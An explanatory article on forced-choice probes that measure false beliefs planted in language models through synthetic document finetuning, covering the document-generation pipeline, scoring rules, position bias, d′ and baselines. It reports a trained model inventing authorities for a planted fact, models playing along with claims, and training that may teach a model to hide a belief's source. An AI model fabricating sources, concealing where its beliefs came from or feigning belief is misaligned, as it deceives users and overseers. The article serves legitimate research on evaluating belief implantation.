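# Forced-choice tests for false beliefs planted in language models

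## What is a planted false belief, and why is asking the model not enough?

A planted false belief is a false claim that researchers have trained a language model to treat as true. In a standard example, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, 2025) further trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, on machine-written documents that gave bad advice about baking cakes, such as preheating the oven to 450°F and putting frozen butter in the batter. Good recipes call for 350°F and butter at room temperature.

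Suppose someone now asks that model how hot the oven should be. If it answers 450°F, it may have absorbed the claim, or it may only have learned that its trainers want this answer. If it answers 350°F, the training may have failed, or it may have shifted the model towards 450°F, but not enough to change its answer. One answer in the model's own words cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers therefore also use forced-choice probes, questions that the model must answer by choosing from a fixed set of options. Here the options would be the planted answer, 450°F, and the true answer, 350°F.

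### What training changes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

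Such products quickly become tiny, so people usually work with their logarithms, called log-probabilities, which turn the products into sums. To produce a reply, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The reply is only one of many the model could have produced, while the probabilities show how likely the alternatives were. A researcher who can read the probabilities doesn't need the model to write anything. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) replace "e" in the text "Is e real or fictional? It is" with the name of an entity, such as Hogwarts, and read off how probable the model makes "real" and "fictional" as the next word.

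All these probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Finetuning trains the model further on new text, adjusting the weights to make that text more probable. After finetuning on enough pages in which bakers preheat to 450°F, the model gives "450" a higher probability whenever a sentence about cakes calls for a temperature, even if the prompt doesn't hint at it. The weights then store the claim in some form. Information in the prompt, by contrast, changes the probabilities only while it remains in the text the model is reading.

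The difference often shows in how a model talks about a claim. When Sutradhar and Roger placed false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it sometimes accepted them, but it then almost always named the prompt as its source. They next trained it on documents about roughly a thousand facts, each document preceded by its fact in a marked slot in the prompt. When given a new false fact in that slot, the trained model used it far more often as if it were its own knowledge. Training had put a habit of accepting whatever the slot contained into the weights. The new fact itself was still only in the prompt, and its effect disappeared when it was removed, but someone reading only the replies could easily have missed this.

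### Three ways to plant a claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three methods of planting false beliefs. The one that needs the least compute is a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation. For each false fact, they had another model write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best.

Editing the weights directly is more targeted. An algorithm finds where the model links a subject to an object and overwrites the link, so that the model completes "The optimal temperature for cake baking is" with 450°F instead of 350°F. This suits claims that fit into one short sentence. Slocum and colleagues wanted to plant whole narratives, so they had to split each one into at most dozens of such sentences, and the edits often implanted one aspect of the story but not the rest.

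Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) changes a model's weights by training it on synthetic documents. Wang and colleagues, and later Slocum and colleagues, used the following procedure.

1. The researchers prepare a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim holds, with background and consequences. Wang and colleagues also prepare a matching description of the true state of affairs, which they use later to build test questions.
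2. They reduce the universe context to a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, a language model brainstorms types of document that might mention it (news stories, textbooks, academic papers), then specific ideas for each type, and then writes the documents.
4. The language model criticises and revises every document.
5. The researchers put a short tag in front of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
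6. They finetune the target model on the mixture with the same objective as in its original training, predicting the next token, but leave the tag itself out of the scoring.

Steps 5 and 6 in this form come from Slocum and colleagues, who usually trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 web pages. They included the tag and the web pages because a model trained on the synthetic documents alone tends to bring up the planted topic in unrelated conversations. With the tag, the model can learn the content while linking the tendency to mention it to a cue that ordinary users never type.

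Wang and colleagues at first thought the revision step had a large effect. They later found that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts hadn't been given the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly. This fits the results of Slocum and colleagues, who varied the documents on purpose and found that consistency with the universe context and plain reinforcement of the claim mattered a good deal, and realism much less.

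In one of their experiments, they kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct instructions used to generate it, so that it ranged from paraphrases of a single text to a wide variety of documents. Answers to direct questions hardly changed, but the models trained on varied documents used the planted claim much more in reasoning that was only indirectly related to it. Two models can therefore give the same answer about oven temperatures even when one has absorbed the planted claim much more thoroughly.

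Researchers plant false beliefs mainly for safety work. A false belief about its own situation can lead a misaligned model to reveal its misalignment, or keep a model from recognising a test. Plausible errors about dangerous subjects can overwrite knowledge that developers don't want the model to have. These uses fail if all the model does is repeat the claim when asked.

### Four classes of planted fact

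How hard a claim is to plant depends on what the model has already learned. Slocum and colleagues sort planted facts into four classes, two of which depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its original training text ends.

| Class | What stands against the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Nothing in the original training text | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of states in January 2025 |
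| Before the knowledge cutoff | Reports of the real event, but no general knowledge of the world | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
| Subtle | Technical knowledge that most readers lack | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Basic science or history | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance (in fact, with the square) |

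The boundaries between classes are rough. Wang and colleagues, who used three classes and no "subtle" one, classed the cake claim as egregious, along with the claim that the results of arithmetic depend on where it is done. The cake claim's wrong oven temperature contradicts many cookbooks, but it conflicts with much less of what a model has learned than the arithmetic claim does.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for a measure of plausibility that would predict how well SDF works. Before any training, they asked the model to rate the plausibility of each of their 24 false facts on a ten-point scale, but these ratings were a weak predictor. They then gave the untrained model forced-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the planted answer. These probabilities were a much better predictor, with an r² (roughly, the share of the variation that a predictor accounts for)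 near 0.6 on most of their measures. With only 24 facts, this is at most suggestive evidence that a model's probabilities can help predict its susceptibility in ways that its ratings can't.

### Why a model's own report may fail

Asking a model usually means giving it an open-ended question to answer in its own words, without a list of options. This can go wrong in at least five ways, which need different remedies.

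Training may leave a trace of the planted belief that is too weak to change the model's answer. Suppose that before training, the model gives "350" a probability of 0.90 after a question about cake and "450" a probability of 0.001, and that a small amount of SDF changes these to 0.60 and 0.05. The planted answer is now fifty times as probable, but the model will still reply 350°F in most conversations, and anyone who only reads the replies will conclude that nothing happened. It is easy to end up with a partly trained model like this. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the planted answers typically took hold somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

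A model may also fail to report a planted belief because the question doesn't cue it. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been finetuned on false information and asked them what it was. Models trained with the tag and the web pages could almost never name it in a single reply. Asking whether the model held any surprising or unconventional beliefs often brought out the planted claim, probably because the synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, so the question resembled them. Models also named the planted fact about equally often whether the questioner described the new information as true or false. Such answers reflect how readily the topic comes up, not whether the model thinks the claim is true.

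Models also refuse and hedge. On open-ended questions about recent events, Wang and colleagues' finetuned models declined to answer about 20% of the time and those without the finetuning about 50%, typically on the grounds that the event fell after their knowledge cutoff. Wang and colleagues scored only the questions that were answered, which is reasonable, but the scores for the two groups of models may therefore be based on rather different sets of questions.

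A model may be playing along, answering as if a claim were true because the prompt or the training seems to call for it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a 2025 replication of Wang and colleagues' experiments, argues that the main weakness of existing tests is that they cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that role-plays believing it. Finetuning does not remove this problem. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training a model on documents saying that a claim is false but that "Qwen3", the model's own name, believes it. The model then acted to a moderate extent as though the claim were true when it was harmless, but much less so when acting on it would have hurt the user.

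Finally, a model may be unable to tell where its belief came from. When a false fact is in the prompt, the model can point to the text. Finetuning changes the weights and leaves no such text, so the model's explanation of how it learned a claim may be made up. Sutradhar and Roger show their trained model inventing authorities to support a planted fact and dismissing the true one as outdated. They later rewarded the model for never naming the prompt as its source, and they concede that this could have taught it not to mention the source without changing how strongly it believed the fact.

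Forced choice helps with some of these problems. Showing the planted answer next to the true one gives the model the cue, and a fixed set of options makes evasion harder. Comparing probabilities can also pick up a shift too small to change the reply. But a model that is playing along can select 450°F as easily as it can write it, and the selection doesn't show whether the claim came from the synthetic documents, the prompt or a guess.

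### What a choice might be taken to show

Whether language models have beliefs in any full sense is an open philosophical question, and researchers in this field mostly avoid it. Wang and colleagues loosely define belief in a fact as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide ...". Belief in this sense comes in degrees, and their gravity model falls in the middle. It solved physics problems with the false inverse-cube law, but it picked the true law when it saw descriptions of both and had to reason about which was right.

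Under this definition, a single choice of 450°F over 350°F proves very little, and even a long run of such choices could support any of three quite different claims.

The most modest claim is that training on those documents made the model lean towards 450°F more than it otherwise would have. This causal claim can hold even if the model still prefers the true answer.

To conclude instead that the model treats the claim as true, we would need to see it favor the claim across different wordings and tasks, including ones where it has no reason to play along. The preference would also have to show in how the model uses the claim, as well as in which option it selects.

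The remaining claim is that the weights store the planted falsehood in an identifiable form, so that a researcher could in principle find it, read it and perhaps remove it. This can be true without the model treating the falsehood as true, and vice versa. A model could store "many people wrongly think that cakes bake at 450°F" in an identifiable form and never act on it. It could also lean towards 450°F because of many small changes spread across its weights, with no single item to find.

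## How is a forced-choice probe built and scored?

Researchers building a forced-choice probe must choose a format, the wording of the options, and a rule for scoring the model's output. Changing any of these can affect which answer scores highest, even if the model stays the same.

### Three formats

The most familiar format is the multiple-choice question. For example, the researcher asks for the best oven temperature for a cake, lists "(A) 450°F" and "(B) 350°F", and has the model pick a letter. Wang and colleagues record the option the model writes. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) instead read the probability of each letter as the next token and take the most probable letter as the answer. This gives a graded result and the model can't refuse, but it only works if the researcher can see the probabilities.

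Researchers can also leave the options out of the prompt and compute the probability the model assigns to each answer after the same opening words. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then compared the log-probabilities of the planted and the true capital. They repeated the comparison with five openings for each country, including a plain statement, an administrative description and a geography note. Because the prompt doesn't list the two answers, their order can't bias the result, and nothing in the prompt indicates that a rival answer exists.

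In the true-or-false format, the model judges one statement at a time, and the score is the log-probability of "true" minus the log-probability of "false". A model may lean towards "true" whatever the statement is. To remove this leaning, the researcher can score a rival statement as well and subtract:

score = [log P("true" | 450°F statement) − log P("false" | 450°F statement)] − [log P("true" | 350°F statement) − log P("false" | 350°F statement)]

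If the first bracket is +1.0 and the second is +2.5, the model labels both statements true, but the difference of −1.5 shows that it leans towards 350°F. Any constant bonus for the word "true" appears in both brackets and cancels. Tian and Rizoiu use this subtraction for the yes-or-no questions in a capital-guessing game, where the capital is either among four named cities or among the other four, so each question has an exact complement. The two oven temperatures are not exact complements, since a model could reasonably reject both 450°F and 350°F in favor of 325°F.

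### MCQ Knowledge and MCQ Distinguish

Wang and colleagues use two automatically generated multiple-choice tests. In MCQ Knowledge, the model answers a factual question about the planted claim by choosing from four options, which may not include the true answer. It scores a point if it picks the planted answer. In MCQ Distinguish, one option is the planted claim and another is the truth.

Suppose an MCQ Knowledge question about cakes offers 400°F, 425°F, 450°F and 475°F. A model that strongly favors 350°F can't choose it, so it will pick 450°F if it assigns that even a slightly higher probability than the other three. The partly trained model from the previous section gave "350" a probability of 0.60 and "450" a probability of 0.05. If its choices follow these probabilities, and 400°F, 425°F and 475°F each get less than 0.05, it will choose the planted answer in MCQ Knowledge and the true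 answer in MCQ Distinguish.

A good score on MCQ Knowledge therefore shows at most that the model can recognise the planted content among other falsehoods. Sometimes it doesn't show even that, because a model can guess the expected option from the context or the phrasing. Wang and colleagues found that models without the false training scored above the 25% expected from random guessing because they could sometimes do this. The next section discusses the baselines needed to judge how much of a score comes from such guessing.

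Only MCQ Distinguish lists the planted claim alongside the truth, so only it can show that the model chooses the planted claim over the truth. But listing the true answer may also prompt the model to recall it, much as the gravity model identified the true law once it was shown both. Wang and colleagues designed their tests with this in mind, varying whether the question draws the model's attention to the possibility that the planted fact is fake and whether the model may reason before it answers.

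### Adding or averaging log-probabilities

Single letters are easy to compare, because each is usually one token. Full answers often differ in length. The most direct score for an answer a of n tokens after a question q is its summed log-probability, L(a | q). Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so extra tokens can only lower the sum. Many researchers therefore use the mean per token, L(a | q) / n. With either rule, let P be the score of the planted answer and T the score of the true one. The planted-answer preference is

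r = exp(P) / (exp(P) + exp(T))

The ratio r runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two scores, P and T, are the same. It depends only on the margin, P − T, since dividing the top and bottom by exp(P) gives r = 1 / (1 + exp(−(P − T))).

Summing and averaging token log-probabilities can pick different winners. Suppose the true answer is a single token with a log-probability of −1.2, and the planted answer has three tokens that average −0.9 each. Summing gives the planted answer a score of −2.7, so the margin is −1.5 and r is 0.18. Averaging gives it a score of −0.9, so the margin is +0.3 and r is 0.57. A researcher who reports only whether the planted answer won will report a failed implantation with summing and a successful one with averaging.

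The summed score is the log of the probability that the model begins its reply with that exact string of tokens. Here that probability is about 30% for the true answer and about 7% for the planted one. The mean has no such interpretation, and it favors long answers whose later tokens are easy to predict. For example, a four-token city name might have a log-probability of −4 for its first token and −0.1 for each of the other three, because they follow almost automatically from the first. Its mean is about −1.08, which is higher than the −1.2 of a one-token rival, although the rival is more than twenty times as probable.

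Tian and Rizoiu use means to compare capitals and sums to compare "true" with "false", and they warn that the two scales aren't comparable. They also note that r compares two named candidates and is not the probability that the model will produce the false capital. Both answers could be very improbable even when r is 0.9.

It is better to avoid the problem where possible by using options with the same number of tokens. "450°F" and "350°F" should have equal token counts in most models, so both rules will agree on the winner. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) used 2,000 four-option trivia questions and matched the wrong options to the right one by subject area, token length and similarity of meaning. Matching is harder for planted claims that take a whole sentence to state, such as the one about Roman concrete and methane. For these, it seems best to report both scores and treat a disagreement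 between them as a sign that the preference is weak.

### One answer, many wordings

Comparing the probabilities of answers can be unfair even when the answers are the same length. A model spreads its probability over every possible string, and several strings may express the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a model that would answer sensibly without the list will put much of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't an option. "Puddle" may then score higher than "whirlpool bath" because "whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase.

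In a test for planted beliefs, the wording of an option can make the score too low or too high. A model that has learned the false law of gravity may assign a higher probability to "the cube of the distance" than to "inverse cube law", the phrase being scored, so the score will be too low. If the synthetic documents repeated one phrase often, training may have raised the probability of that phrase more than that of other ways to state the claim, and a probe that uses the phrase will give too high a score.

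Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing the answer's probability after the question by its probability without the question. In logarithms:

corrected score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral opening)

The neutral opening is a short text, such as "the answer is:", that signals an answer is coming without indicating its topic. A rare phrase has a low probability after both the question and the neutral opening, so its rarity largely cancels out. The score then mainly measures how much more probable the question makes the answer.

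The correction didn't win everywhere. On the largest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, each rule had its own successes:

| Task | Summed | Mean per token | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science exam questions) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

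Nobody had trained these old models on the subject of the test. This matters for planted beliefs because finetuning on thousands of pages about hot ovens may make "450°F" more probable after any request for an answer, including the neutral opening. Suppose training raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.05 after the cake question, and from 0.0001 to 0.01 after the neutral opening. The probability after the cake question rises fifty-fold, but its ratio to the neutral probability falls from 10 to 5, so the corrected score goes down. The researcher may want this if they are trying to discount a general tendency to mention 450°F. Otherwise, they can correct the scores from before and after training with the same neutral probability, taken from the model before training.

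Competition between wordings can only change the winner if enough probability is missing. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the total amount of competition as

Σ over options [P(all wordings of the option) − P(the listed wording)]

and gives a simple check. If all strings outside the list together have less probability than the gap between the top two options, no regrouping of synonyms can change the winner. In the partly trained cake model, "350" and "450" take up 0.65, which leaves 0.35 for everything else. The gap between them is 0.55. Even if every remaining string were another way to say 450°F, the true answer would still win.

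The wording of the question also matters, so researchers usually ask it in several ways, as Tian and Rizoiu do with their five openings. Wang and colleagues also translated their tests into several other languages. The results stayed roughly the same, so it is unlikely that their models had merely learned to complete particular English phrases.

### Preferences for a letter or a position

Lettered options avoid most of the trouble with length and wording, since the model only has to produce "A" or "B", but models often favor a certain option whatever it contains. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two sources of this bias. The model may favor a letter, perhaps because "A" is a more common token than "D", or a position, such as the last option it has read. Moving the correct answer through all four places showed that some models avoided D,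 but this can't separate the two sources because D is also always last.

Researchers still disagree about which option positions models favor, but *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, treats the size of the order effect as well established. It cites early work by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who found that reordering the options could reduce models' performance by between 13% and 75%.

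Newer models do better, though not uniformly. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to every question at A, then at B, then C, then D, using MMLU, a large exam covering 57 subjects. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's accuracy at its best and worst letters. The Chinese version is a smaller sample of the same exam.

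| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step by step | Step by step, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Larger models are generally less sensitive to position, as Li and colleagues conclude, but Qwen3-8B, with a difference of 6.6 points on direct answers, is less sensitive than the much larger Qwen3-235B. Position sensitivity also depends a good deal on the prompt. Example questions can increase it, possibly because their correct answers are spread unevenly across the letters.

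Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduces position bias in most models, and models trained to reason at length before they answer show almost none. But Wang and colleagues found that models which could reason about their beliefs were better at recovering the true fact, so reasoning would change what a probe for planted beliefs is meant to measure. It is safer to have the model answer directly and control for position in other ways.

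The standard way to control for position bias is counterbalancing, which means asking every question with the planted answer in each position equally often. This matters more when a language model writes the questions, as in the tests of Wang and colleagues. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models that write multiple-choice questions tend to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C, while nearly all of them underuse D. If the question writer tends to put the planted answer at B and the tested model tends to choose B, the tested model will seem to hold a belief it doesn't have.

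With two options and access to the probabilities, counterbalancing removes a constant preference exactly. Let m be the margin that the model would show without any preference for a letter or position, and let b be the bonus it gives to option A over option B. Then

margin with the planted answer at A = m + b

margin with the planted answer at B = m − b

and the average of the two is m. If the margins are +2.0 and −1.0, the model chooses A both times. Anyone who counts only letters sees one vote for each claim. The margins show a mild lean towards the planted answer (m = 0.5) and a stronger one towards A (b = 1.5).

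Correcting for answer position is harder with more than two options. Ok and colleagues tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks and found that, with at least three options, accuracy varied by 16.7 points on average depending on which letter held the correct answer. They compared two corrections. One estimates a model's general preference for each letter from a small sample of questions and divides it out, which reduced the difference to between 8 and 10 points. The other asks each question with the options in a given order and in reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities, which reduced the difference to about 8 points. Using both reduced it to around 5.

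The remedies score similarly on this measure but have different effects. Dividing out the preference for letters hardly changed how many questions got different answers under different orders. Combining an order with its reversal reduced the number of such questions by about a third, partly by making the model choose the same wrong option every time. The share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.8. Because a planted answer is also a wrong option, a model choosing it in every order is not enough to show that the false documents caused the choice.

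### Removing the preference from a set of choices

Many commercial models return only text, so the researcher can see which option the model chose but not by what margin. According to *GYROval*, reordering the options is the only workable remedy in this situation. Averaging the choices over both orders helps, but the average still depends on how strongly the model favours one position. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human perception, provides a way to correct for this.

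Take a set of two-option questions and ask each one in both orders. Let H be the rate at which the model chooses A when the planted answer is A, and F the rate at which it chooses A when the planted answer is B. A model that ignores the content has H = F, whatever its preference for A. The sensitivity is

d′ = (z(H) − z(F)) / √2

where z turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1.

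The √2 arises because the model compares two options. Suppose the evidence for each option varies randomly from question to question with a standard deviation of 1, and is d′ higher on average for the planted answer. The model chooses A if the evidence for A minus the evidence for B exceeds some threshold k. This difference has a mean of +d′ when the planted answer is A and −d′ when it is B, and its standard deviation is √2 because the variances of the two options add. So z(H) = (d′ − k)/√2 and z(F) = (−d′ − k)/√2. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) removes k and leaves √2 × d′, so dividing by √2 gives d′.

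Suppose a model chooses A 90% of the time when the planted answer is A, and 60% of the time when the planted answer is B. In the second case it chooses the planted answer only 40% of the time, so the raw score is the average of 90% and 40%, or 65%. The correction runs as follows:

1. z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.60) is 0.25.
2. The difference is 1.03, and dividing it by √2 gives a d′ of about 0.73.
3. A chooser with this sensitivity and no preference for a position would pick the planted answer at the rate whose z value is d′/√2, or 0.51. This is about 70%.

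The preference for A has thus lowered the model's score by about five points. Without counterbalancing, the error would have been much larger. The same model would have scored 90% if the planted answer were always at A, and 40% if it were always at B. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* describes the same distortion in tests of human perception, where the percentage correct is too high in whichever position the person favors. As a reference point, it gives about 76% correct for a d′ of 1 without any bias.

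Published values of d′ aren't always on the same scale. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models act, uses z(H) − z(F) without the √2, which is correct for yes-or-no decisions about one item at a time. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, also describes its d′ as the plain difference, although its task has two options and it defines H and F as above, by whether the target comes first. On that scale, the example would give 1.03. Four-option tasks, like the one in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, need a different conversion, which involves an integral.

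Very consistent models can produce rates of 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of A choices and 1 to the number of questions before computing each rate. If a model chooses A in all 50 cases, H becomes 50.5/51, or 0.99, and z(H) is 2.33. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests how well language models recognise AI-written text, applies a correction of this kind when computing the models' response bias. Its d′ comes from a ranking of the texts and also has a ceiling, which is 3.64 for 100 pairs. Differences just below that ceiling mean little.

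Because H and F are defined by the planted answer, d′ is positive when the model tends to choose the falsehood and negative when it tends to choose the truth. The word "sensitivity" can therefore mislead, since a model that reliably picks 350°F tells the options apart just as well as one that reliably picks 450°F, yet their d′ values have opposite signs. A d′ near zero may mean that the model has learned nothing about the subject, or that it favours the planted answer on some questions and the true one on others.

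### Why the margin is more informative than the verdict

The simplest result of a probe is a verdict on whether the model chose the planted answer. The margin also shows how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other. The cake model chose 350°F both before and after partial training, but the margin went from −6.8 to −2.5.

Tian and Rizoiu observed much larger shifts of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, on 500 false statements for each country and repeated the training with different random seeds. In 15 of 33 cases, the model still preferred the true capital, but the average margin had moved from −18.4 to −0.15 per token. In the cases where the planted capital won, it had moved from −16.4 to +0.30. Training had shifted both groups by similar amounts, and they ended up less than half a unit apart. Someone who looked only at which capital won would have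 concluded that the training had worked for some facts and failed for the others.

The margin also indicates how far to trust the verdict. Ok and colleagues used the gap in probability between the two leading options to identify questions whose answers changed with the order of the options. For a typical model and benchmark, when one question whose answer changed and one whose answer didn't were picked at random, the first had the smaller gap about 85% of the time.

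Researchers who cannot see the model's probabilities can estimate the margin by asking the same question many times, with the model's usual randomness switched on, and counting the answers. If the model picks the planted answer in a share s of its replies, the estimate is log(s / (1 − s)). This works well when s is near 0.5, but an answer with a probability of 0.001 appears only about once in a thousand replies, so early changes in the margin are easy to miss.

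A margin needs to be compared with the shifts that the test itself can cause. In the examples above, switching from sums to means changed the margin by 1.8, and swapping the two options changed it by 3. A planted answer that wins by 0.3 with one option order and scoring rule could easily lose if either changed.

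## What must the choices be compared with?

If a model still prefers 450°F after counterbalancing and under both scoring rules, that shows little until we know how often it would have chosen 450°F without the false documents. That baseline may not be the 50% that random choice between two options would give, because the model has usually been trained on text about the subject, and something in the options may also make one of them look right.

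Prior knowledge can move the baseline above or below 50%. A model that chose 450°F 2% of the time before training and 30% afterwards has changed a great deal, although its score is still below 50%. Another planted claim may start well above 50% because it fits a cue in the question. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) looked at 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, completes correctly. They judged that the model probably relies on cues for 510 of them, as when a model guesses that a person with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden.

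Suppose researchers plant the claim that a Norwegian writer with a Swedish-sounding name came from Stockholm. A model that has never heard of her may well prefer Stockholm to Oslo because of her name. Researchers can check for this by asking the same question about an invented writer with a similar name, whom the model can't have learned about. Saynova and colleagues similarly used invented people to collect examples of models guessing from cues.

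### Guessing with the question removed

Cues in the options are easier to overlook. To measure them, researchers delete the question and have the model choose from the options alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to do this on part of each test and tested it on the rest. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave only the options to 12 models that had no such training, and all scored well above chance. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, did the same with newer models and two sets of law exams.

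| Test | Options | Chance | Score without the question | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50% | 83% | Qwen3-4B, trained to guess |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 4 | 25% | 39% | Qwen3-4B, trained to guess |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | up to 10 | about 10% | 41% | Qwen3-4B, trained to guess |
| ARC (school science) | usually 4 | about 25% | 55.7% | GPT-5 |
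| Ukrainian judges' exam, filtered | 4 | 25% | 51.5% | GPT-5.6 |
| Swiss university law exams | 4 | 25% | 22.8% | GPT-5.6 |

The TruthfulQA result is the most worrying for tests of planted beliefs, because TruthfulQA pairs one true answer with one false one, as a two-option probe does. The 83% shows that the wording contains usable cues, but not that an ordinary model relies on them when it is also given the question.

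In the Ukrainian law exam, the options are complete legal statements, and some of the false ones don't sound like law. For example, the civil code lets a child under 14 perform "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option changes "minor" to "various". In the Swiss law exams, the options only point to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii", so without the question there is no legal wording to recognise.

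Ovcharov had first tried to remove the guessable questions from the Ukrainian exam. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, only the options of each question, in eight different orders, and discarded the questions it guessed correctly at least five times. On the 8,128 questions that remained, Haiku scored only 20.4% without the question, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Researchers therefore need to test their options on the model they are going to train, because it may guess answers that another model couldn't.

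Options written by language models may be especially easy to guess. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues' guessing model did better on that test than on MMLU, even though chance was much lower. This may partly explain why models that weren't trained on the false beliefs beat chance on Wang and colleagues' automatically generated tests.

Still, guessing from the options isn't always a fault in the test. Balepur and colleagues read the models' reasoning on ARC and found that models often worked out the missing question and then answered it. When a model that tried this chose correctly, its reconstructed question matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, report that the strongest models can reconstruct about a quarter of medical exam questions from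 their options. *BenchMarker* (2026) flags a question as bad only if models can answer it from the options but infer a different question. For example, a model might pick "soda can" from a list with foam plates, motor oil and medicine because it is the only drink.

A model shown only the options "450°F" and "350°F" could infer that the question is about baking. After training on a false claim about baking temperatures, it could then pick the option that matches the claim, which would raise its score without the question even if the training had worked as intended. An options-only test is therefore most useful before training, when it shows how much the wording of the options reveals about the answer.

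After training, showing the options under the wrong question is more useful. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses this kind of control, pairing each question with the options from another. A model that reads the question should then fall to chance. For the cake claim, a researcher could offer 450°F and 350°F as temperatures for making yogurt, which needs neither. If training also makes the model choose 450°F here, the model has learned to favor that phrase regardless of the question.

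### A ladder of comparisons

Suppose researchers plant 20 false claims in a model through training, then ask it ten two-option questions about each claim, counterbalancing the order of the options. The model chooses the planted answer 65% of the time. The table compares this hypothetical result with six baselines, each of which rules out an explanation that the earlier ones leave open.

| Compared with | Planted answer chosen | Explanation that the comparison tests |
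|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 50% | The model has no preference at all |
| The model before training | 40% | It already had this preference, or could guess from the options |
| The same training on unrelated text | 43% | Any further training would have done this |
| A matched control | 45% | Any documents on this subject would have done this |
| A second matched control with another random seed | 47% | Training runs differ this much by accident |
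| Unplanted false options in the falsely trained model | 46% | The model now favors falsehoods in general |

The model chose the planted answer 40% of the time before training and 65% of the time after, a rise of 25 points. Comparing the trained model with a coin toss would understate the rise as 15 points.

Some of that rise may have nothing to do with the false claims. Further training makes models forget, and when a model is less sure of the truth, its score drifts from 40% towards 50%. Training on the same amount of unrelated text, with the same settings, shows how large this drift is. Tian and Rizoiu gave a general exam to models trained on false capitals. Accuracy was 4.39 points lower than before training, but only 0.31 points lower than after truthful training, a difference well within the margin of error. Almost all of the loss came from the training itself, so a simple before-and-after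 comparison would have been misleading.

The matched control is a stricter comparison because its documents cover the same subjects in the same style. In the example, the gap is 20 points (65% minus 45%). This is the best single estimate of the falsehoods' effect, though two details can distort it.

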